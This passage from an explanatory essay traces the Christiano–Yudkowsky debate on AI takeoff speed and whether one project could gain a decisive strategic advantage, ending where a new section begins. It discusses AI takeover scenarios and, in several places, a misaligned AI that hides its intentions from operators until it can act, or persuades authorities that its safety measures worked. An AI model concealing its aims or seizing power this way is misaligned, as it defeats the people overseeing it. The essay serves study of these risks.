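# How the 2018–2020 turn toward slow takeoff weakened the case for a decisive AI project

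## The case for a decisive AI project before 2018

In writing on AI risk, a decisive AI project is a single company, laboratory or government programme that gets so far ahead of its rivals that it can decide alone how the world makes the transition to advanced AI. Before 2018, several of the best-known writers on AI risk expected some project to gain such a lead, and some of them concluded that a careful project should get there first and act on everyone's behalf. Between 2018 and 2020, other researchers argued that AI would probably transform the world more gradually, through the work of many groups, which made a decisive project look less likely and less necessary. The argument they were criticizing was about a decade old, and its steps do not all depend on the same assumptions.

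The case concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one, a definition close to the one in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the older case its fullest statement in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He measured takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, as the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* (2014) explains. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano redefined "slow" by the growth of the world economy, so that a takeoff of a few years can count as slow. A takeoff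 might be fast because of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own progress by improving AI research. It might be dangerous because alignment fails, meaning that the system pursues something other than what its makers intended.

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, Katja Grace (2014) separates the question of whether a project will gain such an advantage from whether it will use it to form a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, had defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to ward off any threat to its own supremacy. This could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced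 a few background rules and otherwise left people alone. Bostrom saw a singleton as attractive because it could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve. The danger was that everything would depend on one agency. When a single state goes bad, other states can overtake it, intervene in it or take in its emigrants, but there would be no other states to do this if a singleton went bad.

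### Four premises

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, summed up the "original Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm" as a single AI, built by a single project, that goes through an intelligence explosion by itself and comes out with a decisive strategic advantage. That is a forecast. Turning it into advice, so that a careful project ought to aim for the advantage, takes four premises:

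1. A modest lead at the start of takeoff becomes an overwhelming lead by the end.
2. Alignment must work at the first critical try, because nobody will be able to correct a powerful system that has the wrong goals.
3. Some rivals will be careless, and a careless rival that nobody stops will cause a catastrophe.
4. One project could stop those rivals alone.

The last premise requires what writers in this tradition call a pivotal act, something one project does that removes the danger from all other AI projects. The four claims developed in different texts, and the claim that a lead would grow received by far the most argument.

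### Why a small lead might grow

From June to December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky used their shared blog to debate "foom", their name for a sudden and local rise in the capability of one AI system. Hanson was an economist who had earlier spent nine years in AI research, and Yudkowsky was a founder of the institute now known as MIRI.

Yudkowsky began with optimization, the ability of a process to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Natural selection and human thought both do this, and in each case the products barely change the process that makes them. Evolution produced cats, but cats did almost nothing to change how evolution works. People invented writing and science, but their brains stayed much like those of the first farmers. Progress could accelerate, because one invention leads to others, but the underlying process ran at a roughly constant rate. An AI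 that could redesign its own code could improve every part of the process that does the improving.

In a comment on Hanson's *AI Go Foom*, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a labourer with a wheelbarrow. If the labourer moves at a constant speed *m*, the distance covered after time *t* is *y* = *mt*, a straight line. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance covered, then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the distance grows exponentially, as *e* to the power *mt*. Yudkowsky expected the curve for a self-improving AI to be flat below some threshold and explosive above it. A series shows how a threshold can arise. Suppose each improvement makes *k* further improvements possible. If *k* is 0.5, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which approaches 2, and the process stalls. If *k* is 1.1, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until something outside the loop, such as the supply of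 hardware, stops it.

None of this sets a timescale, and the equation also leaves open whether the growth stays inside one project or spreads through the economy. Money in a savings account also grows in proportion to itself, and Grace asked the reading group why we should expect an explosion from intelligence but steady returns from investment. Yudkowsky expected rapid growth because computers are fast. *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) estimates that a processor running at two billion cycles a second performs about 10<sup>15</sup> sequential operations in a week and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. On that scale, the range between a week and a century is narrow, and a runaway process would have no special reason to fall at the slow end of it. Yudkowsky added that the core argument did not require a foom to happen within a week, and would hold equally well if it took two years.

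In his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky returned to the question and tried to reason from the inputs and outputs of cognitive work instead of from historical analogies. Scott Alexander retells the paper's best-known thought experiment in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Minds that ran a million times faster than human ones would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and would live through the equivalent of the time from Socrates' birth to Turing's death in 20.9 hours. They would surely not still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computer chips, but Alexander points out that at such speeds other inputs would hold progress back. Faster minds would still have to wait for factories and experiments, and much of the later dispute was about how long they would have to wait.

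Bostrom's book connected the speed of takeoff to the size of the gap between projects. Grace reports from the book that leading projects in past technology races were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If takeoff lasts days, a project with a lead of months would finish before the next one started. Bostrom also considered a rival that starts its takeoff before the leader finishes. Because growth accelerates, that rival could be only slightly behind in time but far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. The gap would also depend on other factors, such as how easily ideas leak and whether a government regulates the winner or takes its gains.

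### One chance, and careless rivals

Yudkowsky's 2008 list of positions is the plainest source for the premise about the first try. Yudkowsky held that, by default, researchers with shallow insight would build the first self-improving AI. It would make haphazard changes to itself, most of which would add to its ability and some of which would shift its values. Eventually it would be able to improve itself with guarantees, and its values would then stay fixed forever. Good test results beforehand would not prove that it had been given the right values. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Kaj Sotala (2016) linked this premise to takeoff speed, stating that after a sudden takeoff the AI is in control, with whatever values people happened to give it.

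This premise contains two worries. The first is that there will be no time to correct a mistake, which is less of a concern if takeoff lasts years. The second is that a system's behaviour while it is weak may be a poor guide to its behaviour once it is strong. A longer takeoff gives people more weak systems to study, but it does not by itself make those systems resemble strong ones in relevant ways.

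Yudkowsky's view of the default outcome implies almost directly that some rival projects will be careless, even if nobody is malicious. In his account, good intentions are common, and the better researchers stand out because they understand how small an error could be fatal. If ten projects can each build AGI, and each independently runs a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them fails is about 65 percent. One careful project that builds a safe system but does nothing to stop the others removes very little of that risk.

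In a fundraising statement, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2017), a nonprofit in Berkeley, reasoned backwards in eight steps from a good long-run future to work that researchers could begin at once. It argued that humanity should not choose its long-run future in haste, and so needs a stable period in which to think. Reaching that period would require ending the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody's AGI might cause an existential catastrophe. This would take some powerful new technology, and MIRI thought the likeliest way to get one soon enough was to use AGI for a small number of concrete science and engineering tasks. MIRI said developers should understand what each part of the system was doing and give it only the capabilities those tasks required, since every additional ability would make alignment harder. It expected that most approaches to AGI would be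 hard to align after the fact without delays of several years, so it argued that researchers had to steer early toward designs that people can understand.

The project at the centre of the plan had to be "operationally adequate", which meant it needed strong security, secrecy about research results, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good and a high priority on alignment. It also had to be far enough ahead to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all these conditions. It called the plan its "mainline" success scenario but acknowledged that less likely routes also deserved some resources. The statement describes a pivotal act without using the phrase.

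The eight steps don't specify a takeoff speed. The plan needs a lead long enough for safety work and a technology strong enough to end the danger. A project could in principle have both during a takeoff of several years, but a short takeoff makes them much easier to get, as a small calculation shows.

### Two projects six months apart

Suppose two projects follow the same path, one six months behind the other, and takeoff multiplies an AI system's capability by 1,000. Suppose also that growth is steady, neither project copies the other, and a single number can represent capability.

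Suppose takeoff lasts one week and the leader is six months ahead of its rival. When the leader finishes, its system is 1,000 times as capable as the rival's, and the rival is still about 25 weeks from starting takeoff. The leader can act during those weeks, so a pivotal act is at least conceivable. It could even spend five months of its lead on safety checks before starting and still finish about three weeks before the rival began. But the leader has only a week during takeoff to notice that something has gone wrong, so it has to do nearly all the alignment work beforehand, on systems much weaker than the final one.

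If takeoff instead lasts five years, the rival has completed nine tenths of the same path when the leader finishes. The leader's advantage is then 1,000 to the power of one tenth, or about a factor of two. That is a strong commercial position, but far from enough to overpower the rival and everyone else combined. Spending five months on safety would leave the leader only about 12 percent ahead. On the other hand, both projects, governments and the public would have had years of experience with systems of intermediate strength.

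The second case depends on the assumption of steady growth. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If growth accelerates so sharply that five of them fall in the last six months, the leader ends up 32 times as capable as its rival, even though takeoff took five years. This was Bostrom's point about acceleration: the leader's advantage depends on how much of the growth falls within the length of its lead.

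The premise that a lead becomes overwhelming depends heavily on a fast takeoff. The premise that one project could stop the others depends on it nearly as much, because a twofold advantage will rarely be enough. The need to succeed on the first try is weaker in a longer takeoff but doesn't disappear. The claim about careless rivals depends least on speed, because a reckless developer in year four of a gradual takeoff can still build a misaligned system. The outcome would then depend on whether the many other capable systems could contain it.

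### Early dissent

Hanson never accepted that the lead would grow so large. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he argued that large systems with many interacting parts tend to improve by small steps, and that the world economy, a system made of such systems, should improve most smoothly of all. He restated the position in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), pointing out that overall growth rates have jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times in the last few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Dozens of other factors came and went without such an effect. The gains spread more equally with each successive jump, and Hanson traced all three jumps mainly to better ways of sharing innovations. He concluded that one more new factor, even an AI's ability to redesign itself, was unlikely to let one small team take over the world. In a live debate in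 June 2011, he opposed the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. In his summary, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, he called it quite unlikely that one team could go from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks.

In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky argued that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one heading already assumes most of the conclusion. He wanted to predict what such an AI would do from how it works, as a biochemist can predict what hemlock will do to Socrates without having seen anyone drink it. But in 2008 nobody knew how an AGI would work in anything like that detail. Hanson called his own three cases a useful but weak guide, so neither method justified much confidence.

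The two also disagreed about a takeoff of intermediate length. When Yudkowsky wrote that a two-year foom would be enough, Hanson replied in the comments that the rest of the world might have a year to destroy the AI if it became visible after one year. The reply in the thread was that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard-of. Hanson also objected that many people would regard an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky's plan was for the AI to act on what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, rather than on its programmers' opinions. This addresses the fairness of the result but does little to reassure a government that learns of the project halfway through.

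Christiano contributed a dissent to Grace's summary in 2014, arguing that new technologies usually spread. A small group with an advantage will normally sell or lease it, because a technology is worth more at a larger scale, and if the group keeps it secret, the rest of the world will usually overtake it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. One commenter objected that the team need not match the whole economy, because being stronger than the world's armies, or better at theft, might be enough. Christiano thought others were more likely to seize a rich firm's assets by force than the firm was to rob the world without serious repercussions. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they came as a surprise. Otherwise, he saw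 little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

The case therefore depends on the speed of takeoff. In 2016 Sotala argued that a sudden takeoff is sufficient for a decisive strategic advantage but not necessary. An AI needs an offensive capability that exceeds humanity's defences and enough industrial skill to keep itself running afterwards. Sotala's example was an AI that is superior in biological warfare and only moderately good at logistics and production. If attack is easier than defence, a fairly small edge in one such field might be enough. The calculation with two projects does not account for this possibility because it treats capability as a single number. A project that is twice as capable overall could still have an overwhelming advantage in one field.

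Sotala's argument is more encouraging for a reckless project than for a careful one. An AI that cares about people now living must rule out the most destructive methods, so it may need more sophisticated abilities and a larger lead than an AI that does not. A gradual takeoff could therefore prevent a benign pivotal act but still allow a hostile takeover. From 2019 onward, Kokotajlo and others examined how large a lead one project could keep in a gradual takeoff.

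## February 2018: Christiano's argument that weaker AI changes the world first

The older debate was largely about what a superintelligent AI could do and how quickly one project might build it. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) asked what weaker AI would have done by then. Christiano, who was working on alignment at OpenAI, shared much of the older picture. He expected powerful AI to develop better AI, resulting in runaway growth. But people who believed in a fast takeoff usually imagined a project building AGI in a world much like that of 2018. Christiano thought that slightly weaker AI would have transformed the world by then, and that other groups would have AI almost as good as the leader's.

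He therefore described a slow takeoff as one in which AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky thought this wording was disingenuous. In September 2021 he commented on the essay section by section and then debated Christiano online. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a transcript of both the comments and the debate. In the essay, "sooner" means earlier relative to superintelligence. Yudkowsky pointed out that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to come later, so they expect the big effects at a later date than he did.

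### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

To make the disagreement testable, Christiano predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. World output grows by roughly 3 percent a year, so it doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in eight years takes average annual growth of 9 percent, in four years 19 percent, and in one year 100 percent. Christiano was therefore predicting four years of growth at about six times the usual rate before the first year in which output doubled.

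The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise almost every takeoff would count as slow, because a year in which output doubles normally falls within a four-year period in which it at least doubles. Suppose output grows by 6, 12, 24 and 48 percent in successive years, and then doubles in the fifth. It has reached about 2.2 times its starting level before the fifth year begins, so this takeoff is slow, even though growth went from ordinary to unprecedented in five years. If growth instead stays at 3 percent until it reaches 30 percent in one year and 100 percent in the next, output rises by only 42 percent in the four years before the doubling, so the takeoff is fast despite the year of warning.

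A "slow" takeoff of a few years would be only moderate on Bostrom's scale. The period Christiano counts as takeoff can also begin earlier than Bostrom's, while AI systems are still below human level.

Christiano gave a more direct estimate in an interview on Filan's AI risk podcast (Filan, 2021). He guessed that one to five years would pass between AI that has effectively doubled human productivity and AI that has made human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of it taking about one month, and that his own estimate was probably long for someone worried about alignment. He reasoned that the price of getting the same result from an AI system tends to halve in about a year, which matters little while AI does a small part of the world's work. Once AI systems can replace workers and researchers, running twice as many is more like doubling the workforce. He expected other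 bottlenecks to limit the gain somewhat, but not to stretch the process to decades.

Yudkowsky agreed that the test separated their views. He mainly expected growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. If the AI's later use of the solar system counted as world output, he was happy to predict that no four-year doubling would come first.

### Why a slightly worse AI should come first

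Christiano's basic argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.

The first step of the argument is that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to develop, so if many people are trying, somebody will finish the worse version first. Designers can also trade one quality for another, for example by accepting a system that is slow or expensive to run. Christiano thought the historical record supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

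The profit motive strengthens the argument. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano reasoned that six months earlier, someone could almost certainly have justified spending half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world, because it would have earned them enormous profits in the meantime. The relevant measure is therefore how much better the finished system is than the best one anybody could have trained six months earlier, not how much a single system improves during training.

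Yudkowsky was willing to grant the first step in some sense but called the second a "massively invalid reasoning step". He argued that a precursor may have 19 of the 20 insights that a later system needs and still do far less than 95 percent as much. He knew of no cryptocurrency that had 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but the prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. An almost critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one, but it produced very little power.

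In the debate, Christiano replied that his claim was about what an earlier system could do, and that he had no strong view about how much of the technology it would contain. He argued that if some system could go from modest to world-ending ability in a day, a system built years earlier could have done the same in a month, and would have done it first. This claim is clearer than the one Yudkowsky attacked, and the Bitcoin example does not refute it directly. But the example shows that similar designs can perform very differently, so Christiano needs a reason why performance at the frontier of AI will rise without large gaps. His reason was competition, and its strength depends on how many developers are competing at the frontier.

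Yudkowsky had another objection, which the argument about competition does not address. An AI that can hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its operators has good reason to wait until it can hide all of it, because they would probably catch it if it acted sooner. The ability to conceal might therefore improve smoothly while the behaviour changes all at once. Operators would then see several generations of well-behaved systems and wrongly conclude that the next would behave well too.

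Yudkowsky also thought the argument about profits assumed away the alignment problem. Spending half the money on half an AGI is only worthwhile if the developers can make the system do what they want. If they can't, the most capable system anyone can safely sell might be much weaker than the most capable one anyone can build.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzee brains are about a third the size of human brains, but chimpanzees have built nothing comparable to human technology such as power stations. If tripling the size of a brain and adjusting a few details can make that much difference, a mind slightly worse than a world-changing one might be nearly useless.

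His answer was that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, which has little to do with science or engineering. Simple changes that would have made them much better engineers could therefore go unused for a long time. A process can improve smoothly at what it is optimizing and still produce sudden leaps in something else. Unlike evolution, AI developers are trying to make useful systems, and they will take any easy improvement as soon as they find it.

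Scott Alexander illustrates the point in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* with a company that keeps improving its products but has never set up a sales department. When the chief executive starts one, sales go from almost nothing to millions of units overnight. Most companies try to sell things from the beginning, so this example doesn't show how companies generally grow.

Christiano also put the answer in terms of probability. Before considering apes, you might have thought there was a 50 percent chance that a leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans would happen simply because evolution wasn't selecting for technological ability. The leap would then be at least 50 percent likely even if intelligence has no natural jumps, so observing it could at most double the odds that intelligence does have them. If you had thought the chance was only 5 percent, observing the leap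 could multiply those odds by up to 20. Yudkowsky replied that theories built to explain away a few awkward cases often deserve a low prior probability.

Yudkowsky's more substantial reply was that the human case is evidence about intelligence regardless of what evolution was optimizing for. The brains of early humans adapted to chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and brains of the same kind turned out to be good enough for nuclear physics. Evolution works by adding a small number of genes, so he argued that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must make it capable in a huge range of new fields. He agreed that AI developers were optimizing for generality and that their path might look different. However, he saw no reason to assume that it would pass through systems general enough to double the world economy but not general enough to build a better AGI.

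Alexander tried to estimate how long the step from chimpanzee-level to human-level AI would take. Humans and chimpanzees split from their common ancestor about seven million years ago, and animal evolution spans roughly 500 million years. If AI research since the 1950s moved through the same stages at the same relative speed, that step would take about a year. He called this comparison very unlikely and forced, and he ended up persuaded that the chimpanzee case deserved little weight.

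Christiano's explanation removes much of the reason to expect AI to repeat that leap. But it can't show that AI's path will be smooth, because a small evolutionary change still had enormous consequences. Whether developers will build many useful systems on the way to the same kind of generality depends on how AI works, and apes provide little evidence about that.

### Self-improvement without a sudden start

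Yudkowsky's original case for a sudden takeoff relied on AI that improves itself. Christiano accepted that self-improvement would create a feedback loop but denied that the loop would begin suddenly. He expected AI to be mediocre at improving itself for some time before becoming great at it, so it would speed up research slightly at first, then significantly, and only later radically.

In the debate he gave an example in which AI at some point doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might take only six more months, the one after that three, and so on. If the first doubling took a year, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... months, which approaches 24. The speed of research grows without limit in this idealized series, so it is a full intelligence explosion. But half of the time passes during the first doubling, when the change is still easy to observe and rivals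 can copy it.

Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to this in a later exchange. Christiano claimed that when AI takes over the work of improving AI, it does so at about the pace humans had managed until then. If AI could already compete with humans when doubling its abilities took a year, he saw no reason why it should overtake them only once doubling took ten seconds.

Suppose humans contribute a constant 100 units of output, while AI initially contributes 8 and its contribution doubles every year. Over four years, total output rises from 108 to 116, 132, 164 and then 228, and annual growth rises from 7 to 39 percent. If AI's contribution doubles every month instead, the same increase in output takes four months. Output rises without a jump in both cases, so a smooth takeoff is not necessarily slow. Christiano's argument also requires the doubling time at the crossover to be close to a year,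 which he inferred from the current rate of progress.

Yudkowsky objected that small differences near a feedback loop's threshold can have large effects. In a nuclear reactor, the multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Over 10,000 generations, a factor of 1.001 multiplies the reaction by about 22,000, while a factor of 0.999 divides it by about the same amount. In a series of self-improvements, the same threshold separates a weak process that stalls from a stronger one that takes off.

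Whether AI research has such a threshold depends on whether the loop includes humans. An AI working alone might well run out of improvements if it is below a certain level. But human researchers are already in the loop, and they keep making progress with slightly better tools. Alexander suggests thinking of a breakthrough as the product of human and AI labour. As AI improves, each breakthrough needs fewer human hours, and the number will fall to about a thousandth of an hour before it reaches zero. He notes that in some laboratories interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some problems, so it must be possible to do two thirds of a research project without being able to do all of it.

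This does not fully answer the objection. If AI does nine tenths of the work a thousand times faster and humans still do the remaining tenth at their old speed, research as a whole moves only about ten times faster. Removing the humans would then make it another hundred times faster. Christiano answered that by the time people leave a process completely, they will be improving its output only modestly, because AI will already be able to do their part almost as well. Yudkowsky thought this poorly described how cars replaced horses or how Go programs stopped needing humans.

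Christiano accepted one route to a fast takeoff. He thought it was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. By his reasoning, a long gap between what AI can do and what people let it do would be dangerous.

### Missing insights and thresholds

A fast takeoff could also come from a single discovery, if a group that already had plenty of computing power found the last missing idea and suddenly had a working AGI. Christiano called this the "secret sauce" theory. He said such discoveries did not seem common in the history of technology, and that AI applications in particular had depended relatively little on key insights.

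Yudkowsky listed cases he thought fitted the theory, including fission weapons, the Wright brothers' work on stability, and the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models. He returned to humans and chimpanzees as an especially important example, and named two systems from the AI company DeepMind. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, broke the earlier trend in computer Go. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, surpassed even the first AlphaFold by a margin that astonished specialists. Yudkowsky thought only DeepMind knew how to combine so many existing pieces into one working system.

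Christiano had an economic explanation for AlphaGo. Before DeepMind took an interest, individual programmers had set the state of the art in Go, and a large laboratory can easily outdo an individual. Even then, he estimated that the jump amounted to a few years of progress. Leaping ahead is much harder in a field where many organizations have already made the easy improvements. He put spending on AI research and development at around $10 billion a year in 2021 and expected it to reach trillions before AI transformed the world. He said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

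Yudkowsky doubted that all this money would go to the right place. He thought investors could put a trillion dollars into AI and the decisive prototype could still come from an unfashionable corner of the field, as the first aeroplane did at a time of heavy spending on transport. He said Christiano's scenario required a world with no "secrets" about how to build AGI, using the investor Peter Thiel's term for facts that are knowable but not widely known. He added that a company can keep its lead even when rivals invest billions, and gave the chipmaker TSMC as an example. Christiano agreed that a company could still pull ahead in a heavily funded industry, but thought it would be hard.

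Thresholds are harder for Christiano to deal with because they can produce sudden effects without a sudden discovery. One candidate is universality, the point at which a system can keep learning by itself until it reaches any level of ability. Christiano expected designers to want universality so much that they would accept slower, less economical systems to get it early. The first universal systems would then be too weak to take over anything. Yudkowsky found this very plausible but said it left open the important question of how quickly stronger systems would follow. Someone might run a weak universal system on a hundred times as much hardware, and nothing in Christiano's argument guaranteed that the next stage would take years.

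Alexander illustrates a hidden threshold by imagining that AI's effective IQ triples every year but nobody can measure it properly. An increase from 5 to 15 in one year leads to an article in a minor journal, but an increase from 66 to 200 in a later year changes everything. The growth is regular, but only someone who already knew the right scale and where the threshold was could have predicted the effect.

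The same problem arose with language models. In the online discussion after the debate, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in how well language models predict a standard collection of text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have predicted from this trend which new abilities would appear, or when. Christiano offered to make predictions about whatever Yudkowsky considered important, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it, and expected those measures to change gradually too. This reply is fair for dangerous abilities that people pay for, but less convincing for abilities such as deceiving an operator, which nobody sells and which may matter only above a certain level.

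### Losing control before the economy speeds up

The doubling test also assumes that powerful AI will show up in economic statistics. Yudkowsky thought that regulation would often prevent this. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and most of the remaining time was spent getting permission to sell it, so a faster designer would help very little. AI might be able to build houses or drive cars years before governments allowed it to, but an AI trying to seize power would not wait for approval. In the debate, Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips could still be improved a lot, and that it was unlikely every country would refuse to build more of them.

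Kokotajlo made a more general case against the test in 2020. He argued that people who worry about AI should care about the point of no return, when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risk. This could easily come before growth accelerates, because the two have different causes and delays. To speed up the whole economy, companies need AI that is cheaper than human workers, as well as time to design products, test them and build factories. A single very capable AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be useless for most jobs, but it might be able to control a political faction from behind the scenes. A misaligned AI might not even need that much power. If it could persuade the authorities that its safety measures had worked and that critics were exaggerating, it could wait for its position to improve.

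Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output was still roughly on its earlier trend. Growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850. Anyone watching for faster growth as a sign that power was shifting would have noticed more than a century too late. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on this comparison, and it shows only that power can shift before growth accelerates, as he feared.

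He proposed describing a slow takeoff by the conditions people hope it will bring: smaller failures to learn from before any catastrophe, many different kinds of AI, widespread alarm about the risk, several competing projects near the frontier, and a world already changing rapidly. These conditions could all arise while growth stayed normal, if new products took years to spread. Christiano's test could also classify a takeoff as slow when these conditions were absent. For example, a government might gather the country's computing power in one project and build an AGI that soon escaped control, but was so expensive to run that the economy doubled over four years before it first doubled in one.

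According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano thought companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so they could deploy one generation before a far better one arrived.

The criticism implies that neither passing nor failing the test would show whether one project was decisive. Strong growth would not prove that power was widely spread, because a world could pass the test even though one project had won. A world could also fail it while half a dozen companies had nearly equal systems. Regulation, as Yudkowsky pointed out, would explain why such systems had not yet raised output, but it would not by itself give any one company a lead over the rest.

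### A bet that settled little

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept citing surprises such as AlphaGo as support without predicting any in advance. The two spent much of the debate looking for something to bet on. Christiano expected revenue from Codex, OpenAI's new system for writing code, to start small and roughly double every year. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. His theory was mainly about what happens after AI crosses some threshold, and was compatible with almost anything before then.

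Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a question about AI and mathematics on which their forecasts differed. Christiano (2022) recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he gave AI an 8 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. If his figure was 16 percent, someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano if AI succeeded. If AI failed, they should trust Christiano only about a tenth more than Yudkowsky, from the ratio of 92 to 84 percent. Christiano later added that neither of them had thought about the question carefully enough to justify so large an adjustment.

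In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. The outcome favoured Yudkowsky, who had expected faster progress in mathematics, but Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that, by chance, the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed. The result therefore provided little evidence of a sudden jump, which was the subject of the original argument.

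A bet on economic growth would have been closer to the subject. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano suggested a 25 percent chance that automation would produce four consecutive years of growth above 10 percent before 2045. He would have given a higher figure for a later deadline. The figure was low mostly because he was unsure when AI would transform the economy. Such a bet would also have been impractical for Yudkowsky, who could not collect his winnings if the world ended first.

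### What a twelve-month lead would be worth

Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* that weaker AI would already be transforming the world when AGI arrived. He conceded that a project 12 months ahead of everyone else might gain a decisive strategic advantage. But in a world moving that fast, he wrote, getting 12 months ahead would be about as hard as getting to airplanes 30 years before anyone else.

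The doubling test helps explain the comparison, because a year in which output doubles contains as much growth as about 23 years at 3 percent. A country that had airplanes 30 years before its rivals could have done a great deal with them, but it would have had difficulty getting that far ahead while other countries were working with similar engines, materials and ideas. A leading AI project in a slow takeoff would have the same difficulty, because its rivals would be using AI nearly as good as its own to catch up.

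Christiano also argued that rivals could act before the leading project was ready. If an AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage, then somebody could have spent less a little earlier to gain a large military advantage, and used it to take the leader's assets. Yudkowsky replied that this again assumed everyone could control the most powerful AI they could build. In his scenario, the AI would have improved itself and developed advanced nanotechnology, and a system from six months earlier would not have got 95 percent of the way there.

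If Christiano is right, the premises that a modest lead becomes overwhelming and that one project could stop all the others lose most of their support. A pivotal act is easier to imagine in a world like 2018's than in one where other companies and armies already have very powerful AI. MIRI's plan would also be weaker because it called for developers to give their system only the abilities its tasks required. An AGI limited in this way might be strong enough to dominate a world without advanced AI, but it could easily be weaker than a rival's slightly older system without those limits.

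The argument does less to weaken the premise that alignment must work on the first critical try. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have weaker systems to experiment with, and governments would have some time to respond. But Christiano warned that all this might happen within a few years in a rapidly changing world, and that people could easily fail unless they had prepared in advance. Yudkowsky's example of an AI that behaves well until it can hide everything would also remain a problem if researchers couldn't find a way to detect it in those years.

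Christiano gives no reason to think that rivals will be careful. If anything, a slow takeoff lets more groups build something dangerous and makes it harder for a responsible project to stop them alone. A decisive project could become less feasible while the danger it was meant to remove remained.

Christiano still gave the older scenario, a fast takeoff, about a one-in-three chance, according to Alexander, who talked to him while writing about the debate.

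## 2018–2020: the search for sudden jumps in the history of technology

Christiano regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the rule that a slightly worse version of a technology comes first. AI Impacts had been trying since 2015 to find out how common such exceptions are. People from MIRI and the University of California, Berkeley had founded the research project, and Katja Grace, who summarized Bostrom's book for the book's reading group, was one of the main researchers.

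AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) explains why the chance of a sudden jump in AI progress matters to the case for a decisive project. A discontinuity is a single advance that pushes a measure of progress far above its past trend, and AI Impacts measures its size in years of progress at the previous rate. A large discontinuity would arguably be necessary for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, or for the deployment of a single system to matter more than all the others. If large discontinuities are very unlikely, planning for those outcomes becomes less important.

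The word "arguably" is needed because, as AI Impacts acknowledged, an intelligence explosion could do the same without any discontinuity. It replied that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate the world. It said it would change its mind if quantitative models of AI research pointed to very fast growth.

### Would AI be an exception?

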